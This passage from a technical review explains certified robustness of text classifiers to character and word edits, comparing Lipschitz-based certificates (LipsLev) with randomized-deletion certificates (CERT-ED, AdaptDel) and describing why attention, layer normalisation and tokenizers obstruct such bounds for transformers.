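The sequences (1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) have an ERP distance of zero, because inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance. A filter with weights (1, 1) turns the first into (1, 0, −1) and the second into (1, 1, −1, −1), which are at distance 2. The inserted zero separates two numbers that previously cancelled. A convolution can therefore turn a distance of zero into a positive one, so this layer has no Lipschitz constant for ERP distance.

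The final formula can still hold for a complete network, because M also accounts for the distances between embeddings. It holds for all three kinds of edit with a single filter two characters wide, like the one in the example, but it can fail for wider filters. Let a = 1 and b = −1, and let one filter have the eight weights 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. With an output weight difference of 1, the formula gives G = 2 · 8 = 16. The text "abababababababab" has a margin of 64. Deleting its eighth letter breaks the alternating pattern, so the filter no longer matches the windows that span the gap. The margin falls to 44, so one edit changes it by 20, which is more than G.

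A larger constant repairs the bound for networks with one convolutional layer. Inserting a character turns the q − 1 windows that spanned the gap into q windows. One can pair each old window with a new one that agrees with it on one side of the gap, which leaves one new window without a partner. Adding up the differences within the pairs and the full size of the remaining window gives the constant

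M · Σᵢ (1 + |i − t|) · ‖Kᵢ‖ · ‖w_y − w_z‖,

where t is any chosen position in the window. A position near the middle usually gives the smallest result. For a filter one character wide, this equals the original formula. For eight positions with equal norms it is three times as large, so a sound certificate of this kind would cover about a third as many edits. A finer analysis might reduce the factor, since the change of 20 in the example is far below the 48 that this constant allows.

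LipsLev's published certificates use the smaller constant. They are guaranteed to hold for character replacements at any network depth, but some could be false for insertions and deletions. One can check the certificates for a single edit by running the classifier on every one-edit variant of each certified text.

### Dividing by the constant or penalising it

To train a 1-Lipschitz classifier, LipsLev divides the output of each layer by that layer's constant. In the example, it divides the embeddings by 3 and the filter weights by 0.75, so one edit should then change the margin by at most 1. The margins of "cat" and "catcat" become 0.89 and 1.67. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so dividing layer by layer gives the same scores as dividing the final scores by 2.25.

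The division is part of the training computation, so the gradient passes through it. Scaling up the weights no longer lowers the loss, because the constant G grows in proportion and cancels the gain. Training has to increase the ratio of the margin to G, which determines how many edits the certificate covers.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used SST-2, a two-class dataset of film-review sentences, to compare this with a penalty. They trained networks without the division and added a multiple of G to the loss. At every penalty weight they tried, the network either gave almost the same output for every sentence or had almost no certified accuracy.

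The scale of the weights is a likely explanation. Cross-entropy loss falls as margins grow, and the easiest way to enlarge the margins is to enlarge the weights, which also raises G. A weak penalty does not prevent this, and a strong one can be satisfied by shrinking all the weights towards zero, which lowers the margins along with G. Neither change improves the ratio of the margins to G.

The failed penalty on SST-2 depended only on G, so this test does not rule out every penalty. Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo also leave the weights of image networks unconstrained, but their losses compare the margin with the Lipschitz bound for each image, so shrinking both together brings no benefit.

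### What LipsLev certified

The experiments used four datasets: AG News, SST-2, IMDB (film reviews longer than those in SST-2) and Fake-News (news articles labelled as reliable or unreliable). The main networks had one convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev, on the same trained networks, with the adapted interval method and with brute-force verification, which runs the classifier on every altered text.

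The table gives the percentage accuracy on AG News of networks trained with each of the three norms. Brute force gives the true robust accuracy at one edit. It timed out at two edits, so the only upper bound on robust accuracy there comes from Charmer, an attack that edits characters.

| Norm | Clean | True robust, 1 edit | Interval bounds, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
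|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 65.23 | 47.87 | 27.77 | 32.33 | 32.97 | 11.60 |
| ℓ1 | 69.63 | 54.43 | 18.93 | 34.50 | 37.77 | 12.53 |
| ℓ2 | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |

The ℓ2 version did best in every column. At one edit, it certified 38.80% of the texts, about five eighths of the 62.07% on which brute force showed the network to be robust. At two edits, it certified 13.93%, and the Charmer attack left 46.47% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. It is probably close to 46.47%, because Charmer's result at one edit, 62.20%, was almost the same as brute force's.

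LipsLev's score of 38.80% is lower than the brute-force score, but as with image certificates, a few of the certificates counted in that score could still be false.

In some settings on SST-2 and IMDB, interval bounds certified more than LipsLev at one edit. This is plausible because the interval method accounts only for the edits possible in one particular text, whereas G allows for the worst edit to any text. The networks had been trained to have large margins relative to G, not narrow intervals, which favoured LipsLev.

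The main advantage of LipsLev is speed. Its more accurate ℓ2 version took 0.0097 seconds per AG News text, about 3,000 times faster than brute force (29 seconds) or interval bounds (32 seconds). Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the gain as four orders of magnitude, which is accurate only for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions, which took about 0.0015 seconds against 15 to 18. The difference is much greater at two edits. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 60 has almost 24,000 versions within one edit and nearly 300 million within two, so if checking the first set takes half a minute, checking the second takes about four days.

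Long texts are slow to certify by brute force, but they can be easier than short ones to certify with LipsLev. The constant G does not depend on the length of the text, while the margin is a sum over all positions and can keep growing as evidence for one class accumulates. This is why "catcat" gets a certificate and "cat" does not. Without bias terms, the empty text has a margin of zero, so a text's certified radius is always smaller than its number of characters, which limits short texts. A long text can still have a small margin, because passages that favour different classes offset each other in the sum.

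Constraining the network to be 1-Lipschitz lowers its clean accuracy. The best LipsLev network classified 74.80% of the AG News texts correctly, whereas the small convolutional network that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 89.5%. The architectures and training differ, so the division by G may not explain all of the gap.

Adding convolutional layers lowered LipsLev's accuracy. Gradient attenuation is a likely cause, since dividing by a sum of norms makes most signals far smaller than the bound permits. Each layer's Lipschitz constant is also loose, and this looseness multiplies with depth. Image networks overcame similar problems with orthogonal layers, but those layers preserve ℓ2 length, and nobody has yet found an equivalent for ERP distance.

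### Certificates from random deletions

Randomized deletion provides edit-distance certificates without any Lipschitz constant. Like randomized smoothing of images, it builds a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with a fixed probability p, classifies what remains and returns the most frequent class. RS-Del, the original version from 2023, worked with two classes and was applied to malware detection. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the certificate to any number of classes and applied it to text.

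For replaced words, the argument is short. Suppose an attacker has replaced r words. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original text. Only the other 1 − pʳ of the votes can differ. In the worst case, the winning class loses this share and its closest rival gains it. If the winner leads by a share d of the votes, it therefore stays ahead as long as

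d > 2(1 − pʳ), or equivalently pʳ > 1 − d/2.

Huang and colleagues proved that the same limit on r applies to any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements. Suppose p = 0.9 and the winning class gets 95% of the votes while its rival gets 5%. Then d = 0.9 and 1 − d/2 = 0.55. The certified radius is five words, because 0.9⁵ = 0.59 is above 0.55 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53 is below it.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *AdaptDel* that deletions alone can protect against insertions and replacements, because smoothing only has to make similar texts produce similar collections of altered copies. Deleting words does this because two texts within a small edit distance share most of their words, in the same order. For example, "a great film" and "a grate film" both become "a film" when the second word is deleted.

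Restricting the attacker can increase the radius considerably. If the attacker can only insert words, the original text is the received text with some words removed, and the condition becomes pʳ ≥ 1 − d. In the example, the same votes certify 21 insertions instead of five arbitrary edits.

The deletion rate p also limits the number of edits r that can be certified. A lead cannot exceed 100% of the votes, so pʳ has to be more than one half. A rate of 80% can therefore certify at most three edits, 90% at most six and 95% at most 13. A higher rate raises this limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to work with.

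Huang and colleagues made CERT-ED's base classifier by further training RoBERTa, a large pretrained transformer, on texts with randomly deleted words. The next table shows their results for the best of three deletion rates on each dataset. LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news, and Spam-assassin contains emails. The radii are measured in words.

| Data | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, RoBERTa | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
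|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 | 13 |

On AG News, the classifier receives only seven or eight words of an average text but loses just 1.5 points of accuracy, presumably because a few words often reveal the topic. Accuracy falls most on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single word such as "not" can matter more in judging sentiment. On Spam-assassin and LUN, at least half of the texts reach the largest radius that the deletion rate allows, so the rate, rather than the classifier, limits the median radius.

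Earlier text certificates based on random changes covered fewer kinds of edit. RanMASK masks random words and certifies only replacements, so a single inserted word voids its guarantee. Huang and colleagues compared RanMASK with CERT-ED by counting the texts that each certificate covers. The median count was higher for CERT-ED on all five datasets, although RanMASK had slightly better clean accuracy on the short texts of AG News. They suggest that masking has an advantage there because it preserves the length of the text. TextCRS offers separate guarantees for inserted, deleted and replaced words, but according to Huang and colleagues, its edit-distance radius is zero for any text longer than two words.

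### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others. At a 90% rate, a 38-word news item keeps about four words on average, while a 385-word article keeps about 38. AdaptDel therefore varies the rate with the number of words. A refinement, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and chooses a rate for each group from data.

The certificate becomes harder to prove, because inserting or deleting a word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. The same remaining words can then be more or less likely to result from the edited text than from the original, by a factor that depends only on how many words remain. Huang and colleagues handle this by assuming the worst base classifier that fits the observed votes. That classifier gives the correct answer on the sets of remaining words whose probability falls most, so they assign its correct votes in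 that order, as in a knapsack problem.

The bound depends only on the vote share, the lengths of the two texts and the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. To certify r edits, a program can therefore check the possible numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements instead of every possible edited text.

On four text tasks, the adaptive rates gave stronger certificates with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over the best earlier method. The number of texts grows very quickly with the radius. In the CERT-ED results, a radius of six words on LUN corresponds to at least 10³⁸ texts and a radius of eight on SatNews to at least 10⁵⁵, or between six and seven orders of magnitude per edit. A gain of 30 orders of magnitude therefore adds roughly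 four or five words to the radius.

### LipsLev and randomized deletion on the same texts

LipsLev and CERT-ED both certify about two edits on AG News, but LipsLev counts character edits and CERT-ED counts word edits. Replacing a six-letter word with an unrelated one is a single word edit and may take six character edits. Most typing errors change one word, but adding or removing a space can split a word or join two, which counts as one replacement and one insertion or deletion. One character edit therefore amounts to at most two word edits.

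This allows a comparison at one character edit. CERT-ED's median radius on AG News is two words, so it certifies at least half of the test texts against any single character edit. It misclassifies at most 6.7% of the texts, so at least 43% are certified and correct. LipsLev reached 38.80%, and its clean accuracy was 18.5 points lower than CERT-ED's.

The result reverses at two character edits, which can amount to four word edits. With a deletion rate of 80%, CERT-ED can certify at most three word edits, so it gives no guarantee against two arbitrary character edits. LipsLev, by its own formula, certified 13.93% of the texts against two character edits. CERT-ED's radius of two words does cover two character edits that don't add or remove spaces.

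Much of the difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with certification, because CERT-ED starts from a large pretrained transformer and LipsLev from a small network with one convolutional layer. Still, randomized deletion has the advantage of working with any classifier, while LipsLev has no Lipschitz constant for attention or for tokenizers, which split text into the units that large language models process.

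LipsLev's certificates are deterministic, and each needs one run of a small network. CERT-ED used 1,000 runs of RoBERTa to predict the class and another 4,000 to estimate the radius. Each of its certificates has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with the usual limit of 0.1% for smoothed image classifiers.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the number of runs by weakening the guarantee. Its method, ProxC, replaces the full certificate with a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the classifier's confidence on one randomly altered copy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using unlabelled inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their predicted class.

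Zargarbashi and colleagues demonstrated the reduction in model runs mainly on images, and also describe a version for edit distance. On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the images with 1,950 runs each, while 56.1% passed the ProxC test with a single run. Both methods also needed 50 runs to choose the class. When the full certificate was used only for images that failed the ProxC test, the share rose to 72.4%, with an average of 779 runs.

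ProxC's tolerated share of errors in this experiment was 5%, the same as CERT-ED's error probability. But CERT-ED's limit applies to each text separately, while ProxC's applies to the average over all inputs, so its errors may be concentrated in one class or one kind of text. An attacker who can choose which texts to alter could target those texts.

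## Extending Lipschitz certificates to transformers

Randomized deletion can certify a transformer such as RoBERTa because it treats the network as a black box, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs a bound for every layer. Brau and colleagues note that every standard layer except attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt avoids attention by using shifts to mix pixels, but most language models depend on attention.

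### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Attention averages the vectors from all positions, with weights set by a softmax over the dot products of queries and keys. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant under any ℓp norm.

Suppose each token (a word or a piece of one) is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. Take the three tokens 0, s and −s. The first token's dot products are all zero, so it weights the three equally and its output is their average, 0. Raising the first token slightly to x changes its scores with the other two to sx and −sx, which moves weight from −s to s. Near x = 0, the output rises at the rate

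(2s² + 1)/3.

This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. Since s can be any number, no constant bounds it for every s. Kim and colleagues also showed that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not help.

Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LipsFormer* that it has no finite Lipschitz constant either, because the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. Implementations usually add a small number to the variance, which makes the constant finite, but with the common choice of 0.00001 the layer can still stretch a change in its input by a factor of about 316.

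### What bounded inputs change

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. In the example, keeping s at or below 1 keeps the rate near x = 0 at or below 1. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, studied how the constant depends on the number of tokens n. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), their bound for inputs in a ball grows as √n. Castin et al. also give a bound for very long inputs that does not depend on n.

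Kim and colleagues warned that a finite Lipschitz constant can be too large to be useful. Each attention layer also receives inputs from a different range, which depends on the weights of the layers before it.

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, certify individual images without changing the attention layer. Their method, LoFAST, bounds how far the output can move from its value at the original image when the input moves by at most ε. It adds up two effects:

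- the change in the tokens, with the attention weights held fixed
- the change in the attention weights, multiplied by the size of the vectors they combine.

When the attention weights are fixed, attention is linear, so a spectral norm gives the first effect exactly. The bound on the second effect grows roughly with the square of the input's size, like s² in the example. This growth helps explain why transformers benefit from layer normalisation.

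LoFAST extends to a whole network by using the bound from one layer as the radius for the next, with 1-Lipschitz layers between the attention layers. If the final bound is δ, a margin above √2·δ certifies the image. LoFAST gave deterministic ℓ2 certificates for vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An earlier local Lipschitz bound had certified nothing useful on CIFAR-10. That bound had to cover every pair of images within the ball, but a certificate only needs to compare each image with the original.

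LoFAST uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax, twice the true value. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the constant of 1/2 for every ℓp norm and measures values as high as 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2. Using 1/2 would halve LoFAST's bound on the second effect, but the gain would probably be small because Havens and colleagues found that the first effect dominates. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives another local bound from how attention spreads its weight over the tokens, but only for individual attention blocks.

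### Replacing attention and layer normalisation

Kim and colleagues proposed computing the scores from distances instead of dot products. The weight that token i gives to token j is then proportional to

exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d),

where q is a query, k a key and d their number of entries. A distant token now gets almost no weight, so it cannot pull the output far. In the example, the rate near x = 0 never exceeds 1.65 and returns to 1 as s grows. The constant is finite only if queries and keys share the same weight matrix.

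The bound still grows with text length n, roughly as log n for ℓ∞ distance and √n·log n for ℓ2. For one layer with 100 single-number tokens and weights of 1, it is 11.5 in ℓ∞ and 115 in ℓ2.

Kim and colleagues tested this attention on next-character prediction. With a fixed learning rate, its best loss was 1.008, compared with 1.017 for dot-product attention. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss of a two-layer network from 1.168 to 1.246, though a 16-layer network with the same division reached 1.029. Their goal was to make the layers invertible, and they did not compute certificates. Even after the division, the residual connection around each attention layer lets that block's Lipschitz constant approach 2, and these factors multiply with depth.

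LipsFormer changes a vision transformer in four ways. It rescales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1 before computing attention, so the scores depend on the angles between queries and keys. Its normalisation layer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Each residual block adds a small multiple of its layer's output, typically 0.1 or 0.2 at the start of training. The initial weight matrices have spectral norm 1.

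Qi and colleagues proved that if this multiple is one divided by the number of blocks, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any block. However, their bound for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. For ten tokens, with all other factors in the formula set to 1, the attention bound is 218. Using this value for κ gives a bound of e²¹⁸, or about 10⁹⁵, for the whole network.

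Such a bound cannot certify a prediction. Qi and colleagues instead used it to stabilise training, and ensured it only at initialisation. LipsFormer reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual gradual increase in learning rate, while the same network with dot-product attention diverged. The largest LipNeXt, which keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1 throughout, reached 57.0% clean accuracy.

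### Limiting the weights throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) maintained a Lipschitz bound throughout training by constraining every weight matrix after each step. One of their methods is spectral normalisation, and another lowers only the singular values that are too large. The methods worked best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm.

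They also removed layer normalisation and divided attention dot products by d instead of the usual √d. As in Parseval networks, each block returns a weighted average of its input and its layer's output. To bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, their program first finds an upper limit on the size of the tokens at every layer, then uses these limits to bound the constant of each attention layer.

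A network with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a Lipschitz bound below 2. It had a lower loss than a larger published baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. The table shows results for networks with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The weight limit applies to a rescaled spectral norm.

| Network | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
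|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 |

Lowering the bound to 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary transformer required four times as much training text and a bound too large for any certificate. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than that bound. On one batch of text, the largest value inside this last network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, but a single batch is weak evidence about the worst case.

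Even the bound of 10 is probably too large to certify replaced tokens. Newhouse and colleagues measure each token's vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry. No vector inside this network has an RMS above 1, and the last step multiplies the scores by 8, so the scores have an RMS of at most 8. A change of that size could make all the scores zero and therefore tied. A bound of 10 allows such a change when the embeddings change by 0.8, so no certificate based on this bound can cover a larger change. Replacing a token with an unrelated one typically changes its embedding by about 1.4, if both embeddings have an RMS of 1.

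The enforced bounds still helped with training. The modified transformer diverged without weight limits but trained stably with them.

### From embeddings to edited text

All these bounds apply to changes in vectors, but an attacker edits characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this mismatch, tokenizers, and attention itself as obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers.

Inserting a token at the start of a text shifts every other token by one position. A 100-token text can then differ from the original at every position, and the ℓ2 change can be ten times that of one replacement. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this growth by measuring only the largest change at any position. But under this measure, a radius that covers any single replacement also covers replacing every token. Such a certificate could hold only if the classifier assigned the same class to all texts of that length.

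LipsLev uses ERP distance, which allows for shifted positions, but attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in this distance, even when its inputs are bounded. When each token is a single number, the sequences (1) and (1, 0) are at ERP distance zero, because inserting a zero adds nothing, but attention maps them to (1) and (0.73, 0.5), which are 0.77 apart. The outputs differ because the inserted zero takes a share of the attention weight. Attention based on ℓ2 distance has the same problem, since it maps (1, 0) to (0.73, 0.27). A bound for a whole network might still exist if no real token has a zero embedding, but multiplying the layers' constants would not give it.

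*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) instead treats the text around a token as a distribution of vectors, which allows texts of different lengths to be compared. On a bounded set of inputs, its transformers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 when a token changes but the surrounding distribution stays fixed. An edit also changes that distribution, and for such changes the definition requires only a finite constant, which depends on the set of inputs.

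Tokenization can turn a one-letter edit into a change of several tokens in the network's input. Suppose a tokenizer always takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary, which contains "wonderful", "wo", "der" and "ful". It keeps "wonderful" whole but splits the misspelling "woderful" into "wo", "der" and "ful", so deleting one letter replaces one token and inserts two more.

The effect can spread through a whole text. If the vocabulary consists of "a", "b", "ab" and "ba", the same tokenizer splits "abababab" into four copies of "ab". Deleting the first letter gives "ba", "ba", "ba" and "b", so every token changes. The number of changed tokens grows with the length of such a text, so this tokenizer has no finite Lipschitz constant for edit distance.

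Splitting the text at spaces before tokenizing it limits the effect of a character edit to one or two words. If no word has more than 15 characters, one edit changes at most 31 tokens, counting the space. This happens when the edit deletes the space between two 15-character words that the tokenizer had split into single characters. A certificate based on this limit would have to cover 31 token edits to guarantee robustness to one character edit. A model that reads single characters avoids the problem, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers do poorly on character-level tasks, including a version of the IMDB reviews.

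As of December 2026, no published system is known to certify a transformer text classifier deterministically against all edits within a given edit distance without checking every edited text. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues describes LipsLev, which covers only convolutional networks. The closest result for transformers is the one-layer model verified against programmable transformations, but its guarantee covers only the transformations the user specifies.

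### Smoothing certificates for language models

Randomized smoothing remains the practical option because it needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for language models whose weights are secret. For edit distance, Zargarbashi and colleagues still relied on CERT-ED's randomized-deletion certificate in November 2026.

Other smoothing methods for large language models cover fewer kinds of changes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies only against word replacements. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. CluCERT then makes many copies, hides random words in each and fills the gaps with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, classifies the rest and takes a majority vote.

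If s of the n words stay visible, the chance that at least one of d replaced words is among them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. CluCERT certifies d replacements if the winning class leads by more than 2γΔ of the votes. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how well the filled-in words preserve the meaning. With n = 20, s = 4 and γ = 1, one replaced word requires a lead of 40 percentage points and two require 74. Three would require more than 100, so no vote could certify them.

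The synonyms appear to undermine this guarantee. The formula assumes that hiding a replaced word removes all trace of it, but the program uses the hidden word to choose a synonym. If an attacker changes "good" to "awful", the program may fill the gap with "terrible". Every copy then contains a negative word, so the votes can shift by far more than the formula allows.

The certified radius also applies only to the shortened text. Replacing one word in the full text could change which words the language model keeps, and so change several words in the shortened text.
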